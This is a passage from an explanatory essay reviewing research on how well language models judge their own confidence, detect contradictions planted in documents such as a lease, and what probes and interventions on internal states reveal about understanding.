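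On MATH, the average was higher, at 0.072, and it persisted among equally accurate models. The signal came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where the median was 0.129. Pairs of the same kind showed nothing significant. The researchers examined the written reasoning and found that when asked "can you solve this?", reasoning models often tried to solve the problem first and based their yes or no on the result. Ordinary models had no such result to use, which gave the reasoning models an advantage. That advantage vanished when both models could make an attempt.

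Moran and Whiting define self-knowledge as assessing an ability without using it, so they exclude working through the problem first. The exclusion makes sense for their question, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, since working through a problem is a good way to find out whether one can solve it. With a lease, a model would go back over the clauses about notice before reporting any confidence.

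Confidence was still useful in the study, with an AUC of 0.731 on SQuAD, which is in the usual range for recall. A person with a single model loses little if its confidence reflects general difficulty, but a system that sends each question to the most confident of several models would gain almost nothing. The models' shared estimate of difficulty is also less accurate on the questions where a warning would be most useful. Its correlation with their shared pattern of success on SQuAD was 0.59, but fell to 0.23 once Moran and Whiting dropped the questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

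Moran and Whiting trained a very simple classifier on features of the reasoning that models wrote before answering yes or no, such as its length and words like "maybe" and "wait". The classifier predicted success on MATH, MMLU-Pro and LegalBench better than the models' answers did. It had the advantage of learning from graded examples, but the result suggests that the reasoning contained signs of difficulty that the yes-or-no answers didn't reflect.

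### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

If models don't report their own limits by default, training might teach them to. It would also have to correct cases where a model denies knowing something it can answer. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said no when asked whether it knew the answer to the same question.

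Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models and examined what they had learned. The five datasets were science questions with four or ten options, medical questions with four, and arithmetic questions with four or ten. The models answered without a reasoning trace, and the test questions came from different categories than the training questions. The correlation between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after, and it improved for every model and dataset.

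Some of that gain may not come from better self-assessment, because the first figure is based on numbers the models wrote and the second on a probe attached to the end of the network. The training also left the modified network unable to answer questions, so in practice a system would need to run the original model as well.

The more interesting finding is that the trained scores followed two different things. One was accuracy, which Yax and colleagues define as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The other was output consistency, or how strongly the model concentrates on one option, right or wrong:

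consistency = 1 − H / ln *M*,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options and *M* is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to one wrong option out of four and 0.01 to each of the others. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency but only 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy. Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the test questions differed from the training data. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while medical topics such as ophthalmology were new. In support of this explanation, the scores of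 models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. The same shift appeared across individual questions as they became less similar to the training questions.

Yax and colleagues liken tracking accuracy to the knowledge of an outside observer. A teacher who has marked a student's work knows that the student is weak at fractions, but that record is little help with a new subject. Tracking consistency is closer to introspection. It works on any question and emerges early in training, but it can't expose an error that the model makes consistently. The researchers suspect that nothing inside a model could expose such an error, since a false belief and a true one may produce the same internal signal.

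The P(IK) results are consistent with this. After training only on trivia, Kadavath and colleagues' largest model had an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a story passage. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training raised the LAMBADA AUC to 0.853. A developer who wants a trained score to work on leases would therefore probably need to train it on leases. Otherwise, the score would mostly reflect how strongly the model favors one notice period, whether or not it is correct.

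### Weighing the favourable results against the unfavourable ones

Some results are encouraging. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) tested models on Brazilian university entrance exams and asked them to rate their uncertainty. More than 90% of their answers were right when they reported the lowest levels of uncertainty, and accuracy fell steadily as reported uncertainty rose. This steady decline shows that the ratings separated easier questions from harder ones. The 90% figure alone would not show this, since a strong model can score that high on an exam whatever its confidence.

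The September 2026 results in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* are much worse. A Llama model answered 2,860 questions about a collection of documents without seeing the source passages. Its mean token probability was 57.5 percentage points higher than its accuracy and correlated only weakly (0.208) with whether an answer was correct. Even among the most confident tenth of its answers, only 24.1% were correct. Looking up the passages gave an accuracy of 73% to 85%, so the score was almost useless for deciding when to skip the lookup. Half of these results were produced before the prompt template was corrected, and the earlier template may have made them worse.

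These findings don't really conflict, because a model can be fairly good at identifying hard exam questions and still give a fluent, high-probability answer about an obscure document it has barely memorized. In their review *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe discrimination as generally weak to moderate, and findings on calibration as mixed and task-dependent. Some leading models ranked their own answers better than people did, for example when predicting American football results, but those experiments often had fewer than 50 items. In another study they cite, models, unlike people, failed to adjust their confidence based on their past performance.

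Part of the problem may be asking models about "confidence". In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including the effort the task took and their ability to do it. The best rating for each model predicted its success better than its confidence rating did, by an average of 7 to 10 points of AUC (on a scale of 100). Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates this advantage. But effort was the best predictor often enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, and effort ratings were also less prone to overestimate success. Asking a model how hard a lease was to interpret may therefore be more informative than asking how sure it is.

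The favourable results justify using confidence to decide which answers to check first. Confident answers still need checking, though, because every method here can give a high score to an error that the model makes consistently.

### Confidence in reading a supplied text

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) states that the standard methods were neither designed nor evaluated for answering questions from a supplied text, and that only a few recent papers address the problem. This is slightly too strong, because Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on about 8,000 questions from CoQA, a dataset in which questions come with a supporting paragraph. Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger study but left out the passages, even for SQuAD.

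Kuhn and colleagues' two sets of questions allow a rough comparison between reading and recall.

| OPT, 30 billion parameters | CoQA, with a paragraph | TriviaQA, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.3% | 50.6% |
| AUC of semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Different meanings in ten answers, when right | 1.27 | 1.89 |
| Different meanings in ten answers, when wrong | 1.77 | 3.89 |

When the model was wrong, its ten answers had almost four different meanings on average for trivia questions, but fewer than two for questions about a paragraph. Having a text seems to make a model give the same answer more consistently, even when that answer is wrong, which leaves less variation for semantic entropy to detect. The two kinds of question also differ in difficulty and answer length, so the text may not be the whole explanation. The scoring was also lenient, because it counted an answer as right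 if it overlapped enough with the reference answer. By that rule, "sixty days" would pass for "thirty days", since half the words match.

Kadavath and colleagues found their largest model well calibrated on QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about long passages. They also checked whether P(IK), trained on questions alone, would change when the model was given a text. P(IK) was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Relevant articles also raised the average score on trivia questions, and shorter articles raised it more. This is good evidence that P(IK) can reflect what is in the context window. But it reflects whether an answer seems available, and a lease that includes clause 4 plainly contains an answer about notice.

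Later models aren't always more confident in a correct answer when they have relevant documents. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) took questions that three recent models answered correctly both with and without such documents, and compared the token probabilities. Confidence was significantly higher with the documents in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, it wasn't significantly higher for any model, and for two of the three it was lower.

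Unchanged confidence also doesn't show whether the model used the text. *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) tests for this by sampling answers with and without the text. If the text makes the answers less varied, it has probably helped. If it makes no difference, the method pools both sets of answers and treats agreement among them as a sign that the model already knew the answer. Scattered answers suggest that the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use the text. The method would fail on a lease with an unusual ninety-day notice period if the model ignored the lease. The model would answer "thirty days" with or without it, and the method would treat that agreement as a reason for confidence.

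Two other studies gave models texts and measured their stated confidence, which matched their accuracy poorly. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) asked models to judge the reading level of a text and rate their confidence from 1 to 9. Their confidence ratings were rarely below 7, even on Greek textbooks, where the models performed badly.

The other is Moran and Whiting's LegalBench test, the one part of their study that clearly involves reading. The models had to say whether a contract excerpt contained a particular kind of clause. Gemini Flash's yes-or-no confidence had an AUC of 0.474, slightly worse than chance, while the simple classifier reached 0.788 using the reasoning the model had written before each answer. The result covers only one model and one kind of question. The prompt also asked whether the model could manage without a formal definition,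 which is not quite the same as asking whether it had read the contract correctly. Still, this experiment is the closest here to the tenant's situation, and stated confidence would not have helped her.

Other recent studies include reading tasks but don't report those results separately. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) improved the calibration of five open models, averaged over three tests, but only one of the tests, SQuAD 2.0, supplies a passage to read. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also grouped reading comprehension questions from the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools, with other language tasks. But Liu and colleagues mention a study of simple reading comprehension tasks, in which models that reasoned better were no better at estimating how complex a task was.

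## Experiments with contradictions planted in texts

Even if a model's confidence doesn't warn the tenant about her notice period, the model could still help her by pointing out that clauses 4 and 19 conflict. Researchers test for this by planting contradictions in texts, so that they know what a careful reader should find. The results depend heavily on whether they ask the model to look for contradictions. When researchers asked for a list of inconsistencies in long financial documents, the best models of 2025 found more than 60% of the planted ones. When researchers gave a later model from the same family a short text with two incompatible versions of a name and asked only for the name, it mentioned both versions in fewer than one answer in a thousand. A tenant who asks for a summary also hasn't asked the model to look for contradictions.

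### Comparing sentences in pairs

The oldest way to search for contradictions is sentence-pair classification, also called natural language inference. A classifier takes two sentences and assigns the pair one of three labels. Suppose the first sentence is "The tenant may leave on thirty days' written notice." If the second is "The tenant can end the lease", the label is entailment, because the second follows from the first. If the second is "The tenant must give sixty days' notice", the label is contradiction, because both can't be true. If the second is "The landlord will repaint the flat", the label is neutral, because the first neither supports it nor rules it out.

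The number of pairs to check grows quickly, and even 20 documents make 190. Some conflicts also appear only when three or more passages are read together. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) gives an example in which one passage says that the Smiths always vacation somewhere tropical in winter and another says that they ski every winter. Both could be true, but not if the family takes only one vacation a year, as a third passage says.

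Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, cut down the number of pairs in a set of invented legal documents. For each sentence, their system keeps up to five others with similar meanings. A classifier labels those pairs, and GPT-4o judges the ones that the classifier calls contradictory or is unsure about. Each gives a verdict *v* (1 for a contradiction, 0 for none) and a confidence *p*, and the system accepts a contradiction if

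(p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂) / (p₁ + p₂) > 0.5.

With only two votes, the more confident one wins every disagreement. If the classifier labels a pair a contradiction with confidence 0.90 and GPT-4o classifies it as not a contradiction with confidence 0.95, the score is 0.90/1.85, or 0.49, and the system drops the pair. The contradiction signal therefore has the same weaknesses as stated confidence. The similarity filter could also remove the conflict in the lease before it reaches either model, because a clause about returning keys may not be among the five sentences most similar to clause 4.

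People who read the LegalWiz documents noticed the planted contradiction in only 43% of cases. But when annotators judged pairs of statements that the system had already selected, they agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The contrast suggests that readers have trouble mainly with bringing the two statements together, as Markman found with children, though the annotators' agreement doesn't prove that their judgments were accurate.

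### Asking a model to search a whole document

With a large context window, a language model can read a whole document at once, so researchers can ask whether it contradicts itself, and where, without comparing sentences in pairs. Li, Raheja and Kumar built an early test of this, ContraDoc, which has 449 documents with a planted contradiction and 442 without, averaging about 38 sentences each. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing.

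In their January 2026 follow-up, Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o flagged 76% of the contradictory documents but also 40% of the consistent ones, so about a third of its flags were false alarms. They also checked which sentences the model cited. In about 30% of the cases where it correctly reported a contradiction, the planted sentence was not among them. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of planted contradictions that it both reported and located:

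0.76 × 0.70 = 0.53.

Some of the other correct verdicts were probably lucky, since a model that flags 40% of consistent documents will sometimes flag a contradictory one for the wrong reason. The scoring is a little harsh, though, because a model gets no credit for citing only the original sentence that the planted one contradicts. Tan and colleagues improved the citations with a procedure that a tenant could also follow by hand to check a lease. They deleted the sentences the model had cited, asked again until it found nothing more, and then had it filter the combined list.

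Gokul and colleagues made the search harder by hiding conflicts in sets of several documents. They tested two Claude 3 models and two Llama models on 1,867 sets, more than a third of which contained no conflict. These models made the opposite mistake to GPT-4o on ContraDoc. They missed many conflicts, but were usually right when they flagged one. Conflicts within a single document, like the one in the lease, were the hardest to find.

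Some of the conflicts the models missed may not have existed. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the contradictions, and two human experts who checked a sample recognized 84 of the 100 that involved one or two documents but only 17 of the 40 that involved three. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that the conflicts are subtle, but one of their published three-document examples contains no conflict. Two of its passages are identical and describe a successful painter, and the third says that he devotes himself to a single pursuit.

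A planted contradiction can also be too easy to find if it doesn't sound like the text around it. To prevent this, LegalWiz rejects a document if planting the contradiction raises its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text's tokens on average, by more than about 5%. But a single sentence has little effect on the average over a whole document. In a document of 1,000 tokens, a new sentence of 20 tokens could have 11 times the perplexity of the one it replaced and the document would still pass, because 11^(20/1000) is about 1.05.

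*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding of these searches, a benchmark called FIND. Financial experts planted one inconsistency in each of 375 professional documents, spending about two hours on each. The median document is 35,000 tokens long, two and a half times the length of the lease. In one document, a table gives a school district's total enrollment as 5,155, but the rows add up to 5,208. The model has to list every inconsistency it can find, quote the passages involved and explain the problem. It gets credit if the planted one is on its list.

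GPT-5 found 64% of the planted contradictions and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-5.5 found 76%. Kensho also built the benchmark.

| Documents | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% | 92% |
| Credit reports on pending bond deals | 12,000 | 67% | 83% |
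| Companies' quarterly filings | 63,000 | 73% | 84% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 63% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 60% |

Length seems to matter even among documents of the same kind. After controlling for source and type of inconsistency, Lovering and colleagues found that the two best models' scores fell by 2.6 percentage points for every additional 10,000 tokens. All seven closed-source models missed the inconsistency in 78 of the documents, whose median length was 76,000 tokens. GPT-5 did worse on structural problems, such as a reference to the wrong table (54%), than on numerical ones (68%).

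GPT-5 also listed inconsistencies that nobody had planted, and experts judged 52.5% of a sample of these to be real errors in the original documents. That judgement is uncertain, because the experts initially agreed on only 59% of the items and settled the rest by discussion. Naturally occurring errors may also be harder to find than planted ones. In 45 financial reports where analysts had come across mistakes, mostly in the sums of long tables, the best models found only 7% to 11% of the known errors.

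### Questions that don't mention a contradiction

Most people who give a model a document want it to answer a question rather than check the document for contradictions. *WikiContradict* (2024) tested models on conflicting passages from Wikipedia, using some prompts that asked a factual question and others that asked directly whether the passages conflicted. In *Who's Who* (2024), researchers gave models all the conflicting passages for a question without saying that they conflicted. Models generally did better when there were more conflicting answers, so a single disagreement may be the easiest kind to overlook.

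Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, planted three incompatible answers to the same question in 5,000 words from Wikipedia. For example, the text might name three different capitals of Xaltruvia, an invented country. On average, the models gave just one of the three in about 80% of their written answers, and Gemma-2-9B did so in 98%.

The answer a model preferred depended partly on details irrelevant to the truth, including the spelling of the invented names. Stating an answer five times instead of once made the odds that Llama-3.1-8B would favour it 63 times as high, but only 2.3 times as high for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Qwen2.5-32B sometimes mentioned the conflict, but resolved it by choosing the latest answer in one arrangement of the document and the most frequent answer in another.

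In a later talk, *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı (2026) named this behaviour, in which a model receives incompatible evidence and returns a single answer without revealing the conflict. It differs from hallucination because part of the text supports the answer. Checking that every claim in a summary has a source would therefore not catch it. The tenant's summary would pass such a check, because the lease supports every line.

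In the most extensive test of this kind, Östling and Kurfalı hid two conflicting names in real news articles (*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, April 2026). For example, one article might mention John Delcroft, the original lead vocalist of the invented band Cinderfax, while another gives the vocalist's surname as Quellman. They then asked 12 models who the original lead vocalist was. The two names usually appeared in different languages, and each model answered 2,400 queries at each text length.

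GPT-5.2 never gave both names in the 2,400 answers when the text was about 1,000 words long, and did so 13 times when it was about 25,000 words long. No model gave both names more than 23 times at either length. The results were much the same when the whole text was in one language, so mixing languages doesn't explain them. With the longer texts, several small models often found neither name, but GPT-5.2 almost always found one.

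However, the prompt ended with an instruction to answer with only the full name, so a person who followed it could not have mentioned the conflict either. Östling and Kurfalı chose this instruction to imitate an ordinary lookup, and they reran some of the tests without it. The table shows how often each model gave both names, counting the 600 single-language queries as well.

| Model and length of text | With the instruction | Without it |
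|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 of 3,000 | 1,113 of 3,000 |
| GPT-5 nano, 1,000 words | 1 of 3,000 | 367 of 3,000 |
| GPT-5 nano, 25,000 words | 0 of 3,000 | 12 of 3,000 |

Removing one sentence from the prompt raised the rate at which GPT-5.2 mentioned the conflict from less than 0.1% to 37%. Östling and Kurfalı's conclusion that models such as GPT-5.2 "consistently fail to detect conflicting information" is therefore too strong, since their original figures mostly measure what the model reports when told to be brief. They rightly stress that most conflicts still went unmentioned. The 63% of answers that still gave one name are better evidence of a problem than the original figures, because nothing prevented the model from mentioning the other name in a text of only two or three pages. Some of the planted pairs aren't strictly contradictory, since a newspaper can have two editors,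 but someone who asked who edits it would still want both names.

### How much explicit reasoning changes the result

Östling and Kurfalı also ran the reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting, because people rarely spend much computation on a simple lookup. They warn that their findings may not hold at higher settings. In the FIND tests, by comparison, GPT-5 produced an average of 11,000 tokens per document. The two experiments differ in the instructions, the amount of reasoning and the kind of conflict, so comparing their scores can't show which difference matters most.

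*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* tested models on contradictory spatial relations. GPT-4o flagged 15% of cases, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o4-mini flagged 91% and 99%. All the models received the same instructions, which asked for a step-by-step analysis before the answer. GPT-4o therefore also had the chance to reason in writing, but it lacked the other two models' training in how to reason.

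More closely matched models suggest that such training has a smaller effect.

| Ordinary model | Flagged | Similar model trained to reason | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | DeepSeek-R1 | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9% | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 31% |
| Qwen2-7B | 22% | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41% |

The two "distilled" models are small and were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The gain is about 20 percentage points in each row, but only the first row compares models with the same base. Much of the 84-point gap between GPT-4o and o4-mini probably comes from other differences between them.

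One of these is how well they could work out the positions. When the researchers described a consistent map by giving each place's position relative to the previous one, GPT-4o got more than 70% of the relations wrong, while o4-mini got at most about 3% wrong. A model that can't combine the directions can't detect that they contradict each other. GPT-4o therefore seems to have missed the contradictions in this test because it didn't draw the necessary inferences, rather than finding them and not mentioning them. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) reports a similar result for pictures. GPT-4o located the objects almost as well as o4-mini but was worse at inferring how they were arranged, and prompting models of its kind to reason step by step improved their answers.

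The 99% also calls for caution because every set of relations was contradictory, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. The 380 cases may not be independent, since the maps had 20 places, which make exactly 380 ordered pairs, and the questions may all have been about one contradictory map.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help with ordinary prose. In Gokul and colleagues' tests, it improved Claude 3 Sonnet's detection of conflicts by 31% but worsened Llama-3.3-70B's by 26%. Reasoning seems most useful when the conflict appears only after several inferences, as in the version of the lease with the inspection. The example of the two band members' names requires no such inference, and changing the instructions alone made a large difference there.

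### Contradictions between a model's own answers

A model can also reveal a problem by contradicting itself. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* tested for this by asking models about every pair in a group, such as which of two historical figures was born first. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, at least one answer is wrong, which is clear without looking up the dates. The researchers estimated how many answers they would have to reverse to get a consistent order, then divided that number by the number of pairs.

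Twenty figures make 190 pairs. On a list that included obscure medieval writers, GPT-4o made 26 reversals (a score of 13.7%) and o4-mini made 28 (14.7%). On recent figures such as Steve Jobs, the scores fell to about 1% and 4%. The models contradicted themselves more where their knowledge was probably weakest, so self-contradiction can also serve as a rough signal of confidence.

These answers came from memory, but another task required the models to read a text. Its ten statements fixed all the family relationships among eleven people, and the models had to work out how any two of them were related. GPT-4o got 13.7% of the relationships wrong, DeepSeek-R1 9.8% and o4-mini 2.0%. In one case, DeepSeek-R1's answers made the same person both a great-grandfather and a grandmother. Because the text was consistent, at least one of those answers had to be wrong.

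Consistent answers are much weaker evidence of comprehension. The researchers imagine a model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre. It would never contradict itself, and neither would a model that had read only clause 4 of the lease.

Knowing more facts doesn't necessarily make a model more consistent either. The researchers trained two small models on dates and map coordinates. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the positions of US states rose from 27% to 96%, but it was no more consistent when it had to combine those positions to say which direction one state lay from another. Qwen2-7B also learned more facts, but it became less consistent on all five sets of questions.

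### What silence about a contradiction means

A model's failure to mention a conflict is good evidence that a document has none only if the model would probably have reported one. Suppose one lease in ten contains a conflict and the model never raises a false alarm. If the model reports 76% of conflicts when asked to search for them, as GPT-5.5 did on FIND, then a lease in which it reports none still has about a 2.6% chance of containing one. At the 37% that GPT-5.2 reported in answer to an open question, the chance is 6.5%. If the model has to answer with only a name or a number, the chance stays at almost exactly 10%. The rates would differ for real leases, but a summary that mentions no conflict is weak evidence that there is none.

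Silence is harder to interpret as evidence of the model's understanding. Kurfalı lists three possible explanations and says that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The model may never represent the conflict, it may represent it but lose it in later layers, or something like repetition or position may override it. Calling the behaviour "blindness" suggests the first explanation, although the definition covers only what the model writes.

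The rerun with GPT-5.2 shows how little we can infer when a model doesn't mention a contradiction. Only two of its answers gave both names under the original instruction, so at least 1,111 of the queries that later produced both names had first produced only one. The model could find and report both names in those cases, so its failure to do so at first wasn't evidence that the text was too hard for it. It may or may not have registered the second name the first time, since it could have stopped at the first match.

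If a model is explicitly asked to look for contradictions and doesn't report one that is there, that is stronger evidence of a failure, but still not evidence that it misunderstood the individual statements. Follow-up questions would help to diagnose the failure, as they do with human readers. The tenant could ask what each clause requires, and then whether a single letter sent thirty days before she leaves would satisfy both. If the model answers correctly, it could have compared the clauses earlier but either didn't do so or left out the result.

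## What a model's internal states show about meaning and conflict

When a model gives one notice period and leaves out the other, its answer doesn't show whether the network represented the conflict. Researchers can look for signs of the conflict in the vectors the network computes as it reads, which is also the right place to look on a model-based account of understanding. But finding information inside a network is much easier than showing that the network uses it.

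### Probes and what they can miss

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off a model's internal states. To build one for leases, researchers could collect 1,000 leases with conflicting clauses and 1,000 without, run the model on each, and record its vector *x* at a chosen layer. Training the probe means finding weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

*w* · *x* + *b*

is positive for leases with a conflict and negative for the others. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, a lease with *x* = (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe reports a conflict. The researchers then test the probe on leases it wasn't trained on. The language model itself doesn't change.

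A probe's high score on new leases shows that the vectors contain something correlated with conflict, though it may not be conflict itself. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give the example of a probe trained on texts that mention politicians. It may learn to detect people, or politics, unless the contrasting texts rule those out. If the leases with conflicts were longer than the others, the probe could learn to detect length instead.

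Detecting a property with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found a clear case in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Their probes could distinguish right answers from wrong ones at certain positions in the text, but altering the model's internal state at those positions had no effect on the confidence it stated, so its stated confidence didn't depend on that copy of the information.

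Intervening on a model's internal states gives stronger evidence. Researchers can push a vector in a chosen direction (steering), replace it with an average so that it carries no specific information (ablation), or copy it from one run of the model into another (patching). If a direction seems to represent conflict, they can add it while the model summarises a consistent lease and check whether the summary warns of a conflict. They would also need to compare the result with the effect of equally large changes elsewhere in the network, since any large change might alter the output.

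In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers found a feature, or direction in the internal states of Claude 3 Sonnet, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it wrote, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature clearly can affect what the model writes. But such an extreme setting is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use, so Kumaran and colleagues checked that their own changes stayed within the model's normal range.

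### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models have the kind of internal organisation that understanding requires. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding by what a model connects.

At the first level, called conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. For example, both the Golden Gate Bridge's name and "the colored bridge in SF" activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A model with a comparable feature for notice periods would treat "thirty days' written notice" and "one month's warning in writing" as descriptions of the same kind of obligation.

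The second level, understanding the state of the world, means connecting things to form facts and updating those facts as the situation changes. The main evidence comes from Othello-GPT, the small network mentioned earlier, which researchers trained only on lists of moves. One move can flip many discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds a given square. Yet the network produced legal moves even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training data.

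Simple probes for black and white discs mostly failed on Othello-GPT, but more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. A second team then succeeded with simple probes by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers looked for the wrong property. When either team altered the network's internal representation of the board, for example by flipping a disc, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

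Principled understanding, the highest level, means replacing many separate facts with a rule that generates them. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. It soon got all the training examples right but did badly on new ones, much like LOOK-UP, the program with a table of falling distances. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it got nearly all the new ones right as well. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle with 113 steps and to combine rotations with identities such as

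cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

A rotation of 126 steps goes once around the circle and stops at 13. The researchers disabled this rotation mechanism and, separately, everything else in the model, and could follow how the mechanism gradually replaced the memorised answers.

Beckmann and Queloz concede that this evidence has limits. Othello is a closed world with 64 squares, and the addition network has a single layer. Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because shortcuts worked well enough by then. Researchers also disagree about whether a sparse autoencoder, a second network commonly used to find a model's features, finds the ones the model really uses. Larger models do contain specialised mechanisms, including one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that tracks how close a line of text is to its end, alongside memorised fragments and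 crude rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think it is more useful to ask which mechanism a model uses for a given task than whether models understand in general.

Their argument works against the claim that training on text can produce only superficial word statistics, because a single counterexample is enough to refute it. It gives much less reason to think that a chatbot uses its better mechanisms when it reads a lease. Othello-GPT also always had one correct board to represent, whereas a lease with two conflicting notice periods doesn't describe any single consistent situation.

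### Who did what to whom

Even if a model represents how the parts of a sentence relate, it may organise that information differently from people. For *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) scanned the brains of 30 people as they read 108 sentences. Many of the sentences used nearly the same words in different roles, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

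For each pair of sentences, they measured the similarity between the two patterns of brain activity and between a model's two vectors, then correlated the two sets of similarities. They also had 502 other people rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table gives the results from the brain's language areas for the 918 pairs that shared much of their vocabulary. Transformers are the kind of network behind today's language models.

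| How the sentences were represented or rated | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the sentence's structure | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate vectors for each role, such as who acted | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4's direct ratings of similarity | – | 0.838 |

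The transformers' vectors made sentences with swapped roles look too similar. Software that compares lease clauses using one vector per clause might therefore treat "the tenant must give the landlord notice" and "the landlord must give the tenant notice" as near duplicates, since they use the same words.

Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine word meaning and sentence structure as the brain does. They stress that this doesn't mean transformers lack information about roles, and their results suggest that transformers have it. When they asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, its ratings matched people's better than any other method's. The role-based model, which had the highest correlation with brain activity, also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles.

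The transformers in the table are a poor guide to current chatbots. *Human brains track who did what to whom*, a news report from November (Dolan, 2026), lists them as ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and OpenAI's embeddings. Several are designed to compress a sentence into one vector, whereas a chatbot keeps a vector for every token and can go back to any of them. However, Fodor and colleagues also tested the layers of Llama 3, a more recent chat model, and most layers had negative correlations too.

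Brain activity may not be the right standard for comprehension either. People's ratings of the sentences had almost no correlation with the brain activity of the people in the scanner, but nobody would conclude that the raters had misunderstood the sentences. Comparisons between models and brains can also change with the method used. Dolan describes a 2021 study in which transformers' vectors predicted nearly all the predictable brain activity, and a 2024 reanalysis that attributed much of this success to how the researchers had divided the data for testing. Murphy (2026) argues in *No country for old linguists* that similarity between a model's representations and the brain's doesn't by itself identify a shared mechanism. By the same reasoning, a difference between them doesn't show that the model failed to understand. Beckmann and Queloz can accept the brain results, since they also think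 that models' mechanisms differ from human ones.

### Looking for conflict inside a model

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues looked inside models as they read conflicting passages, which none of the work above had done. They used ContextConflict, a set of 5,781 cases adapted from ten existing datasets. GPT-5 wrote conflicting passages or added dates for about 30% of the cases, and the rest kept their original text. Seven models had to choose the right answer for three types of conflict and write a balanced summary for the other three. The summaries were graded with the unevenness score described earlier, where lower is better.

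| Type of conflict | Cases | How the passages differ | GPT-5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential | 787 | Their reasoning leads to different conclusions | 43.6% right | 24.8% right |
| Misinformation | 1,004 | Some are false | 61.5% right | 27.5% right |
| Temporal | 960 | They are true at different times | 68.0% right | 19.5% right |
| Granularity | 1,020 | Some are more specific | 20.2 unevenness | 34.4 unevenness |
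| Perspective | 1,010 | They take opposing views | 29.8 unevenness | 36.9 unevenness |
| Ambiguity | 1,000 | They describe different things with one name | 26.1 unevenness | 41.5 unevenness |

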